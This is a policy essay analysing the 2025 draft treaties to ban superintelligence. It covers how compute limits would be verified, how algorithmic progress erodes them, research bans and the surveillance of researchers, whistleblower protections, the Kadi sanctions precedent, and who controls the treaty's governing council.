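Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that confidential computing may suit a treaty well. It isolates a computation inside the hardware, so that even the machine's operator can't read it, and the chip can certify what it ran. They were less encouraging about zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the private data. As of early 2025, these needed enormous amounts of extra computation and did not hide the model's design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled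 Guarantees* (2025) describes special chips that could confirm that a training run met agreed limits without revealing the exact figures. These chips can't be used to monitor data centres that lack them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the most concrete recent design, which does not need a chip that both sides trust. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The inspector would receive only the hashes. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator could confirm that nothing else had leaked out.

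Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must send the data behind them to a separate secure facility. Computers there repeat the work and check it against the rules without showing the inspector the contents. These checks can catch even rare misreporting. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record.

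Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not built the device, although they think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. The scheme also creates a privacy risk, because the operator must keep the original data behind every hash for as long as the agreement requires. A company that runs a chatbot would have to store its customers' questions and the answers they received. Foreign inspectors would learn very little from the system, but the company's own government might be tempted to seek a search warrant for the stored conversations.

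Simpler steps could also help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend building AI data centres away from other computers and military sites, so that inspectors see less unrelated information. They expect low-tech methods to be critical if governments need verification soon. The November draft tells the Technical Body to develop better technology, but no article requires it to choose the least revealing method that works. Such a duty would impose little burden and would give companies a specific ground for complaint.

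### How fast the limits lose their force

All this monitoring depends on dangerous training needing a large cluster. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters can do the same training, so the limits on computing power have to fall to stay as effective.

If the required computation falls by a factor of *r* every year, a limit has to shrink by a factor of *N* after ln *N* / ln *r* years. With the November draft's figure of *r* = 3, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one after ln 16 / ln 3, or about 2.5, years. The 100-fold drop from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would take about 4.2 years, after which a run just large enough to need supervision today could produce what the ban now forbids.

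The rate may be much higher. Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the November draft, cites estimates in *The Closing Window* that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table applies both ends of that range and adds a 10-fold rate for illustration. The last column uses MIRI's estimate that a home computer has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP shrinks to 10<sup>22</sup> | 16 H100s shrink to one | 16 H100s shrink to a home computer |
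|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 14 months | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 13 to 14 months | 8 months | 11 to 15 months |

Improvements in algorithms also weaken the limits before any treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues judged their limits against the algorithms of mid-2025. By October 2026, some 15 months later, training that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with those algorithms would take about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> at the 3-fold annual rate of improvement. At the 60-fold rate it would take about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is below the level at which the draft begins supervision.

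These calculations show how sensitive the limits are, but they make poor forecasts because the estimates differ by a factor of 20 and progress can come in jumps. Past rates also reflect a period when researchers were free to experiment, so progress under a ban would probably be slower. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues set their limits below the level they expected to be dangerous, so the limits could erode somewhat before they became unsafe.

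The drafters want their research restrictions to slow this decay, so that nobody has to monitor home computers. Barnett thinks governments would likely need some such restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. If imperfect restrictions reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.2, the 16-chip limit would still take about 15 years to shrink to one chip. But the ban might last for decades, and even at that rate inspectors would eventually have to visit people's homes. The public's privacy under this plan therefore depends on how closely governments control a much smaller group of researchers.

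### When running an AI becomes dangerous

The November draft leaves people free to run existing models because, as Scher and colleagues write, AIs as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to "substantially advance the creation of superintelligence". If an AI can do useful AI research, a data centre could contribute to superintelligence by running it to look for better algorithms, without training anything large.

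Developers have since reported large increases in how much of their research AI can do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's claim also rests on its own measurements.

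Evidence also suggests that these systems remain limited. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

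Current AIs don't seem able to replace a good research team. But the premise requires more than that, because an AI can also substantially advance research by making human researchers faster. The premise was reasonable in August 2025, but copying it into a treaty today would be risky. The drafters foresaw this and warn that monitoring becomes harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement takes effect.

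The draft doesn't clearly provide for retesting the premise. Article XIII lets the Technical Body require evaluations of models that developers train or modify under the agreement. Its wording doesn't cover older, unmodified models, which on the first day of a ban would include the most capable AIs in the world.

If the premise failed, the enforcing body would have to supervise inference, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". Barnett describes two approaches. Inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as AI research or work on biological weapons, which may mean examining what people ask their AIs to do. Or they could check only that chips run approved models, which would keep users' conversations private. The second approach is much better for users, but it works only if the approved models are harmless. If an ordinary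 chatbot is also a capable AI researcher, inspectors can't tell whether a use is forbidden just from knowing which model is running.

The 16-chip limit would also protect fewer people. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so even small clusters would need monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think keeping a model's weights in a few secure locations is more promising, but governments can't do that with weights that developers have already published.

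The November draft could allow this expansion without an amendment. Under Article VII, monitoring is meant to prevent "prohibited activities", such as large-scale training, and forbidden AI research is also a prohibited activity. The Technical Body chooses the monitoring methods, subject to a veto by either Council member, so it could move from measuring electricity to examining users' requests by changing a list of methods. If the treaty barred inspectors from reading those requests without an amendment, the Council would at least have to explain the change to every member state.

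## Research bans and the people they bind

Limits on research affect individuals, unlike limits on chips, which mostly affect companies and governments. Article VIII of both 2025 drafts controls or forbids certain work on AI and chips, and Article IX provides for monitoring the people who could do it. A researcher could break these rules by working on a laptop or giving a lecture.

### What the drafts restrict

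The September list, in Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, has five categories of restricted research. The November list has four and begins with an assurance that the agreement restricts "only" research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification.

| Subject | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or efficient | Significant steps toward superintelligence, or dramatic cuts in the computation needed |
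| Decentralised training | All methods, and any method optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that evade the training limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only work that meets the general test |
| Making AI chips | Any advance | Any advance |
| Designing AI chips | Any gain in performance or efficiency | Any gain in performance or efficiency |
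| Specific applications, such as medicine | No exemption in the article | Permitted, unless the work advances general abilities |

The September wording is broad. The methods used to create frontier models (the most capable ones) include selecting training data, so a student who found a better way to remove useless web pages from that data could be doing restricted research. Prompting, which means wording requests to a finished model, is exempt because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The category for AI beyond machine learning has no lower limit, so on a literal reading the list would include research on a new chess program that uses the kind of rule-based AI programmers have written since the 1950s.

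Scher and colleagues proposed a considerably narrower research ban in November. In their notes, they mention other approaches that the agreement might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Neuroscientists could continue their work until any such restriction took effect.

The November list is less clear about chips. Suppose an engineer reduces a chip's power consumption by 2%. The list covers any design that is more efficient, but its opening sentence exempts work that doesn't materially help anyone build superintelligence or evade verification. Scher and colleagues include efficient chips because a data centre that draws less electricity is easier to hide. A 2% saving would hide very little, so the engineer has a good argument for exemption, but would have to make it to the body that wrote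 the classification.

The notes also partly undo the narrowing. They describe research as restricted if it advances AI "capabilities or performance", whether or not it is a step toward superintelligence. They include better algorithms for inference, although the article's entry mentions only training. A cautious university lawyer would probably advise people to follow the broader version.

### Secret from birth

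A Research Controls division inside the enforcing body would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but the researcher's government must monitor it and make it available to the division. Prohibited research (called "banned" in the September draft) must stop. Neither draft provides a test for which class a project belongs in.

Researchers can ask the division where the boundaries are and ask it to move them. This is a useful right, and almost the only one that either draft gives them against the enforcing body. But the division has no deadline for answering, and nothing protects a researcher who relied on an answer that the division later changed.

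The ban also forbids member states to share or encourage prohibited research, for example by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues sensibly want to prevent a company from splitting a forbidden project among several countries, with an employee in one operating chips in another. But the article has no exemption for knowledge that was public before the treaty. If the division prohibited work on some family of training methods, a university might not know whether it could still teach the 2024 versions from a textbook.

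The drafters' main precedent is American nuclear secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts all data about making atomic weapons unless the government decides that publication is safe. This applies even to data that a private citizen works out alone, so lawyers call it "born secret". Scher and colleagues want the Research Controls division to make the everyday decisions about what is restricted, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear data.

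Nobody knows whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the United States government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule. The precedent also fits AI imperfectly, because governments controlled most knowledge about nuclear bombs from the start, while companies and universities around the world already know how to train large models.

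Both drafts require each government to create a secure way to report and contain restricted discoveries that people make by accident, but no clause protects the person who reports one from punishment. The penalty clause also seems to contain a mistake. It requires governments to deter people from conducting *restricted* research, which includes the controlled research that the preceding article allows. A prosecutor probably wouldn't charge someone for an authorised project, but the word should be "prohibited".

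### Who would be watched

Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty lets the agency interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in "adjacent areas". The agency may also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories, and monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts".

The November draft removes location tracking from the list of monitoring methods. This is an improvement, because knowing where someone works is much less intrusive than knowing where they are. But the methods "could include but are not limited to" those on the list, so the division could reintroduce location tracking without changing the article.

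The November draft also changes who conducts the interviews, giving that role to the United States and China, which would supply the auditors too. A researcher in Nairobi might therefore have to explain her work to American or Chinese officials. Her own government may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, which helps if she fears the foreign officials but threatens her if she wants to tell them about a secret project her government runs. Neither draft provides for a lawyer, a record of the interview or a right to refuse to answer a question.

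Penalties must be proportionate but severe enough to deter. Scher and colleagues mention imprisonment as a precedent and suggest that governments consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes, but neither the United States nor China has joined it.

The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a gentler precedent. It kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that nobody else would hire them to build bombs. A ban would put many AI researchers out of a job, and paying them to do harmless work may well be more effective than watching them. The articles include penalties but no funding to pay them.

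The burden of these measures would depend on what counts as an adjacent area. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups. The last two columns below are illustrative and assume that everyone is interviewed once a year, that an interviewer can conduct 200 interviews a year, and that the process wrongly casts suspicion on one innocent person in a hundred.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed | Wrongly suspected each year |
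|---|---|---|---|
| Those trusted to lead a frontier project | Under 150 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 25 | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 | 700 |
| Employees of the main hardware companies | 1 million | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million or more | 50,000 or more | 100,000 or more |

The first figure is an estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, of how many people he would trust with an enormous computing budget. Scher and colleagues reached the second by counting the 2,708 contributors listed for six major models and then allowing for companies that don't publish such lists.

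The articles don't fix the size of the group that could be monitored. A programme covering 5,000 people could be fairly humane, because inspectors would know most of them by name and a few officials could review every suspicion properly. A programme covering ten million would be mass surveillance. Chip design is on the restricted list, so hundreds of thousands of hardware employees could qualify as working in an adjacent area, although Scher and colleagues think monitoring their companies would be cheaper. People who have worked on restricted topics also stay in the group indefinitely, so someone who trained language models in 2023 and now teaches school could still be monitored in 2045.

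A ban would also come under pressure to cover more people. Scher and colleagues believe that a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret project, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI. Catching them would mean watching a much larger number of innocent people.

Newer methods might reduce the intrusion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which MIRI published in June 2026, considers over 20 options. According to MIRI's summary, they include international search warrants and automated reviews of training code that involve a human only when necessary. An automated review could spare most researchers an interview. A warrant would let inspectors search, but it would also protect researchers if an independent judge had to sign it.

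### The alternative and the drafters' defence

Most of the other plans don't restrict human research in this way. Miotti's treaty defines algorithmic improvement, but responds to it by lowering the limits on computation. Scholefield and colleagues found the same approach in other proposals, one of which would revise its thresholds every couple of months. Their own treaty relies on audits of developers above a threshold. The main prohibitions in *A Narrow Path* concern AI systems, so a person who invented a better training method with pencil and paper wouldn't violate its ban on AIs improving AIs. One reader of *A Narrow Path* called this the plan's main weakness, because monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop algorithms from improving.

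Miotti imposes one duty on researchers that the 2025 drafts do not. Civilian AI developers would have to share evidence of dangerous development and suspected violations, so keeping quiet about a colleague could be an offence.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it on the empirical ground that a ban limiting only computation will fail as algorithms improve. They argue that much better algorithms probably exist, because people learn from far less data than today's models need. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that limits on chips would be useless.

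This argument is strong when applied to training algorithms. Miotti's approach gives researchers more freedom at first, but it could eventually lead to inspections of everyone else's home computers.

The argument for banning research is weaker for chips than for algorithms. Both drafts measure clusters by their computing capacity, so a chip that is twice as fast counts twice as much toward the limit. The monitors would also track new chips from the factory onward. Better chips would make concealment somewhat easier, but they wouldn't make the threshold obsolete, as better algorithms would. The drafters could probably permit modest improvements in chips without endangering the ban.

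Critics might answer that governments can't suppress ideas, and the history of encryption gives them some support. American export rules treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, and officials placed secrecy orders on hundreds of patent applications in the field. The LessWrong essay *Restricting Dangerous Research* recounts that opponents printed the algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and that Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, on the internet. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper Chip, which would have given the police a back door, but it never got past a prototype.

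AI research may be easier to restrict than encryption was, because a leaked training method is of limited use to someone without a large cluster, whereas anyone could run PGP at home. Scher and colleagues also expect most researchers to obey the law, citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But the biologists helped write those rules and knew the reasons for them. Researchers are less likely to cooperate with a division that can prohibit their work without explaining why.

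The free speech objection is harder to dismiss. If the division declared a method dangerous and nobody could publish on it or discuss it, outsiders couldn't check whether the decision was careful, foolish or corrupt. Scher and colleagues show that a lasting ban needs secrecy about some results, but their reasons don't justify denying the accused researcher a hearing, which could be held in private.

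### Reporting violations and reporting abuse

The 2025 drafts give their strongest individual protections to whistleblowers. Article X covers employees, officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Governments must prevent dismissal, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and other retaliation. Confidentiality agreements that would limit such reports are void. Member states must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and safe transit.

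Scher and colleagues included whistleblower protections, among them an asylum clause, because the nuclear system lacks them. A scientist who tells the IAEA about a secret bomb programme has no protection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the government finds out. The asylum clause has older precedents. A 1949 American law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but noted that people might see this as bribing citizens to betray their countries.

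It is less clear whether any of this protects someone who reports the enforcer. Article X covers information about "violations of this Agreement" and other activities that seriously risk human extinction. Every example in the article involves somebody evading the ban, by hiding chips or falsifying declarations for instance. The general wording is broader than the examples, though, so the answer depends on what kind of abuse the person reports:

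- An inspector sells a company's training data. The drafts require inspectors to protect sensitive information, so this is probably a violation, and the person who reports it has protection.
- An official reveals a whistleblower's name. Both drafts expressly call this a violation.
- A government plans a military strike on a data centre as a pretext for seizing territory. The drafts forbid this, so a report about it should qualify.
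- A government repeatedly questions a professor because she criticised a minister. The drafts permit interviews and don't prohibit political motives, so a report might not qualify.
- The Research Controls division prohibits a method in order to help one country's companies. The division has the power to classify research, so a whistleblower would have to show that favouritism violates the agreement, and no article mentions it.

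The clause therefore works best against abuses that break a specific rule. It works badly against abuses of discretion, which are probably more likely.

The November draft protects whistleblowers who inform the enforcing body or a member state, but not those who go to a newspaper or a human rights group. The right to inform any member state is valuable because an engineer who distrusted both Washington and Beijing could report to Switzerland, if it had joined, and ask for asylum there. This is one of the few safeguards in the draft that the two leading governments couldn't easily block in advance.

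If a government punishes a whistleblower, the Executive Council decides whether that government has violated the treaty. In the September version, the Council could reach such a finding by majority vote, but in the November version, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

The duty to prevent retaliation falls on member states, so it may not protect the enforcing body's own staff. Because international organisations usually have immunity from national employment law, an inspector who lost her job for exposing the Director-General might have no court to turn to. The IAEA deals with this by accepting the jurisdiction of the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal. The new body could do the same, but neither draft provides for it.

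### What an accused researcher could do

Suppose a doctoral student in Nairobi develops a way to use cheap computers to train a model that reads X-rays. The November draft permits and encourages medical research. But the division decides that her method would also dramatically reduce the cost of training general-purpose AI, and it prohibits the work. The Kenyan agency fines her, and her university withdraws her paper.

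She could ask the division to reconsider, but it needn't hear her or give reasons. She could also challenge the fine in a Kenyan court, which could check whether she did the work and whether the penalty was proportionate. But the court would be under pressure to accept that her method was prohibited, because the division makes that decision and overruling it could put Kenya in breach of the treaty. Only states can use the dispute procedure, so she would need the help of the government that fined her.

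If someone reported her by mistake, she might never learn who, since informants can remain anonymous. The whistleblower article would also prevent her from suing an informant who acted in good faith. That rule is probably necessary to encourage reports, but it makes the lack of any procedure for the accused more serious.

Neither 2025 draft creates a court or gives individuals a right to complain about the enforcing body. Miotti's treaty has only a clause requiring states to settle disputes peacefully. *A Narrow Path* would initially rely on national regulators, and Scholefield and colleagues on a network of national institutes, so a developer could presumably go to the national courts. That may be adequate in a country with independent judges.

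The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, comes closest to proposing an international court. It suggests that a protocol could include "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes", along with a council, an agency and a joint laboratory. It would matter a great deal whether individuals could use that mechanism or only governments.

### The Kadi case

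In 1999 the United Nations Security Council set up a committee to administer sanctions against the Taliban, and soon extended the sanctions to Al-Qaida. States had to freeze the assets of anyone on the committee's list and bar them from travelling. The 2025 drafts mention similar asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps to take before Protective Actions against "a State or other actor", so these measures could also be used against individuals.

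In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of Al-Qaida without giving him a hearing or showing him any evidence. The European Union copied the listing into its own law and froze his assets, and he sued. In 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance largely declined to review the listing because it came from the Security Council. The student in Nairobi would face the same difficulty, since her court would also be applying someone else's classification.

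The European Court of Justice reversed that judgment in *Kadi and Al Barakaat v Council and Commission* (2008). It reviewed the EU regulation that carried out the UN decision, without claiming the power to annul the decision itself. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and to property. The judges left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could try to repair the procedure.

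The Security Council required European governments to freeze Kadi's money, but their own court now required a fair procedure first. In December 2009, partly in response to such cases, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests from people on the list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, became the first Ombudsperson in 2010.

At first the Ombudsperson could only present observations to the committee, and any member could still keep a name on the list. The EU had meanwhile sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. Its General Court annulled that listing too in September 2010, and noted that the Ombudsperson couldn't overrule the committee.

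The Security Council strengthened the Ombudsperson's office in June 2011. Until then, a single government could keep a person on the list by refusing to agree to their removal. The Ombudsperson now spends several months collecting information from governments and talking to the petitioner, then assesses whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. If she recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council for a decision. Nobody used either method to override Prost during her five years in office.

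The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after listing him, once the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case. The Court of Justice still ruled on the EU's appeal in *Commission v Kadi* (2013). It held that the authorities must provide evidence for at least one adequate reason for a listing, and that the listed person doesn't have to prove his innocence. Judges could examine secret evidence without necessarily showing it to him. The court also found that the Ombudsperson, even with her new powers, did not provide effective judicial protection.

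The court had good reasons for that view. The Ombudsperson depends on governments to share their intelligence voluntarily, cannot award compensation, and for years worked on a consultant's contract. Still, the office would be a large improvement on either 2025 draft. The accused person starts the review, so it doesn't depend on anyone else noticing the abuse. An outsider examines the evidence, and a restriction she recommends lifting ends unless the enforcing body acts to keep it.

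A similar rule would suit the November draft. If an independent reviewer recommended clearing a researcher, the restrictions on that researcher would end after 60 days unless both the United States and China voted to keep them. Neither country could then use the system against a personal enemy without the other's help. The September draft could require a two-thirds vote of its Council of 15 to keep the restrictions.

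Publishing an algorithm can't be undone, whereas a government can refreeze a bank account it released by mistake. A reviewer would therefore need to make separate decisions about the researcher and the research. The student in Nairobi could get back her job, her passport and the money she was fined while her paper stayed secret until a more careful review. This would address most of the drafters' worry about leaks.

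The Kadi case also suggests that such a remedy won't appear just because it is fair. The Security Council acted after a powerful court had made its sanctions difficult to enforce in Europe. Kadi could afford to litigate for over a decade, and European judges at the time were willing to confront the Security Council over terrorism. Judges might be more hesitant if government lawyers told them that a wrong decision could lead to human extinction.

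## Who governs the ban and who carries it out

A reviewer like the Ombudsperson could help an accused researcher only if the governments in charge of the enforcing body respected her findings. In both 2025 drafts, those governments sit on the Executive Council, which chooses the Director-General, supervises the staff and approves challenge inspections. Everyone else's protection against abuse therefore depends heavily on who has a seat and how many members must agree before the Council can act.

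### A Council of 15

If Anyone Builds It's September proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, models its three organs on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Conference of the Parties meets at least once a year, and each member state has one vote. It decides overall policy, adopts the budget, considers compliance problems that the Council reports, and elects ten of the Council's 15 members.

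The other five seats are reserved for the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The drafters chose these countries because they are the original nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the drafters think would have struggled without all five as central partners. But the five countries' votes count the same as anyone else's.

The table shows the smallest group of states that could decide or block a matter. It assumes that everyone present votes and that majorities count only members present, which the draft doesn't make clear.

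| Matter | All 15 attend | Only ten attend |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary decision | 8 | 6 |
| Block an ordinary decision | 8 | 5 |
| Appoint or dismiss the Director-General | 10 | 7 |
| Block an appointment or dismissal | 6 | 4 |

The draft's best protection against collusion is the difficulty of winning and keeping enough votes to control the Council. A state would need seven allies to control a full Council. A superpower could find seven governments that depend on its aid or army, but it would have to keep finding them because the Conference fills five of the elected seats each year. The United States and China together would still need six more votes, and the five permanent members together would need three.

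The safeguards against abuse by the Director-General are weaker. Six friendly states could keep a Director-General in office against the wishes of the other nine. The Director-General may also create and disband the agency's divisions, and so could abolish Legal and Compliance if its lawyers raised objections.

The power to dismiss a bad Director-General could also be used to remove an independent one. José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, lost his post in 2002 after the United States campaigned against him. Governments voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of those present supported the dismissal. The International Labour Organization's tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The September draft could make a similar campaign harder by requiring two thirds of all Council members, not just those present, to vote for dismissal.

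The Conference has less control over the Council than its power to elect members suggests. Annex A sets out how the regions share the elected seats, and the Conference can revise the treaty's annexes only when the Council recommends it. If most members came to think the distribution unfair, they would have to ask a Council elected under that distribution to recommend a change, or try to amend the treaty.

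Large states also have some influence through their funding. All members would pay according to a scale derived from the UN's, under which the United States currently owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. Either could cause a large shortfall by withholding its share. The Council may set a ceiling on contributions, and a low one would make the agency less dependent on any single government. The draft also invites voluntary payments, but only for purposes such as safety research and training. That restriction is sensible because it would keep a rich country from paying for inspections of a rival.

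If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that a centralised agency like this one requires more trust, and that governments might not believe it could stay independent of its most powerful members. It mentions two alternatives. A treaty could centralise only what it must, such as the limits on training, and leave verification to the member states, or it could begin with just the United States and China. The November draft combines the two.

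### A Council of two

The November draft gives votes only to the United States and China, which decide by consensus. The Council may invite other countries of its choice to speak in its discussions and may show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

Scher and colleagues defend this mainly as a concession needed to get both powers to join. They add that a small Council can change the rules quickly, and that each power can keep checking the other with its own intelligence services, giving up as little autonomy as possible.

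The draft gives the two governments all the votes as well as a veto. It's difficult to imagine either of them letting eight other countries order an inspection of its data centres over its objection, but that is an argument only for the veto. Scher and colleagues cite the American–Soviet missile treaties as precedents for leaving verification to the parties. Those treaties limited the arsenals of the two governments that ran them, whereas the draft would limit what a university in Kenya or a company in Brazil may do.

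They also describe the Council as emulating the "NPT's Board of Governors", by which they must mean the IAEA's board. That board has 35 members, so the comparison makes very little sense for a council of two, though it made some sense for the September draft.

Other countries might join anyway. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to attract nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, by imposing economic sanctions. In a separate post, MIRI argues that a ban can work without worldwide membership, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can detect and deter projects elsewhere. If MIRI is right, the ban would be sturdier, but a small country would have even less bargaining power because the coalition wouldn't need it to sign.

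The ban could hardly function without access to Taiwan's chip factories, but both drafts would have Taiwan follow the rules without joining. It already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites through a three-way agreement with the United States. Taiwan would then have inspectors in its most important industry but no vote in any organ. Under the November draft, China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would be one of the two governments directing the Technical Body.

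### What a veto protects

Taiwan would presumably rely on an American veto. That might work well as long as Washington cared about the outcome, but a veto protects other countries only as far as it suits the government that holds it.

If India had 40 declared data centres, Article V would allow the Technical Body to order it to merge them into five, however much that cost. Only the United States or China could veto the order, and neither has much reason to use its political influence to protect Indian data centres.

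A year later, the Technical Body decides that the order was unnecessary and tries to withdraw it. By now Chinese cloud companies have won many of the Indian customers, and China vetoes the withdrawal. The rule that was supposed to restrain the enforcing body now prevents it from correcting its mistake. The drafters have good reasons for wanting the ban to be difficult to relax, but a veto can equally preserve a restriction that never made anyone safer.

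A veto also can't make anybody act, so it wouldn't help a company whose training run was waiting for the two inspectors' signatures.

The largest gap in the design is its weak protection against collusion between Washington and Beijing. The Council needs their agreement to work, but that agreement is also enough to let them misuse it. For example, they could exempt their own companies' medical and industrial models from the training limits while refusing similar exemptions to everyone else. Each would have a commercial reason to consent. Their rivalry might prevent this most of the time, but the ban presupposes that they have learned to cooperate on AI, and closer cooperation would weaken the protection their rivalry gives other countries.

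### What happens when the two disagree

Only Council members would fund the Technical Body, and they would set the scale of contributions. This spares poor countries the cost but deprives them of any influence over the budget. Adopting a budget apparently requires consensus, so either power could block the Technical Body's funding without leaving the agreement. Article III has no rule for a year when no budget is adopted. Letting the previous year's budget continue would solve most of the problem.

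The rules for the Director-General create a similar difficulty. Both powers must agree on an appointment, and the article doesn't provide for an acting head if a term ends while they disagree. Dismissal also needs consensus, so a Director-General who openly favoured China could stay until the end of the four-year term, although the United States could veto the Director-General's decisions one at a time.

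A deadlock would affect the governing body's powers differently. Emergency changes to the thresholds would lapse, which protects the public. But training runs that need approval couldn't start, so a dispute over something like tariffs might stop a hospital in Peru from training a large diagnostic model. Monitoring of chips already in declared facilities would continue until the money ran out.

Scher and colleagues leave room for more Council members and expect candidates to have significant power or specific leverage over AI. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would be an obvious candidate. More members would make collusion harder, but if the consensus rule stayed, each newcomer would also get a veto. If every member independently objected to one proposal in ten, the share of proposals that fail with *n* members would be 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 19% for two members, 41% for five and 79%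 for 15. Under majority voting, a Council of 15 would block only about one proposal in 30,000. Real governments vote in blocs, so these figures exaggerate the contrast, but they show why the drafters couldn't simply apply the November voting rule to the September membership.

A double majority might be a better compromise. The Council could have 15 members, and a decision would need a majority that included both the United States and China. Each would keep its veto, which it could credibly insist on, but the two would need support from six other governments to impose anything on the world. They might still refuse, because sharing votes would reduce their power. The November draft gives up on sharing votes before negotiations have begun.

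### Separate bodies and a network of institutes

The other plans try to avoid putting so much power in one council. Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* divides the work among an international commission, the joint laboratory GUARD and a tribunal. The tribunal, rather than the enforcer, could make the final ruling on whether the enforcer had broken the rules, but this wouldn't help much if the same few governments ran the commission and picked the judges.

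The laboratory, GUARD, also creates a conflict of interest for the governments that sponsor it. One reader of *A Narrow Path* described the core idea as a kind of Manhattan Project for AI with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD could win over the industry by selling stock and subscriptions to its models. That would be a serious mistake, because the governments behind GUARD also write the rules for everyone else and would profit whenever those rules kept a competitor out. Even without revenue, they would have a reason to keep the prohibition strict, since their laboratory would be allowed to do what others may not.

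The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would create the same temptation by allowing very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. However, it would separate scientific advice, given by a commission, from political decisions, made by a council. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance. If the commission had to publish its advice, outsiders could at least see when the council tightened a rule that the scientists considered strict enough.

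The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on a network of national institutes and has no central council to capture. A government could still pressure its own institute, but it would find the others harder to influence. The risk of abuse depends largely on how many institutes must agree before a company has to pause. If one is enough, any government can use its own institute to halt competitors. If all must agree, a government can protect its national champion by telling its institute to object. With majority voting, the network would resemble the September Council, except that technical officials would replace most of the diplomats.

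| Design | Capture by one state | Collusion between two | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| September draft | Needs seven allies on a full Council | Needs six more votes | Rare, since a majority decides |
| November draft | Hard, since the other power can veto | Sufficient for full control | Either power can cause it |
| *A Narrow Path*, Phase 1 | Harder if the tribunal is independent | Harder if the tribunal is independent | Possible if the bodies disagree |
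| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Easy for one institute, hard for the network | Depends on the votes needed for a pause | Likely if every institute must agree |

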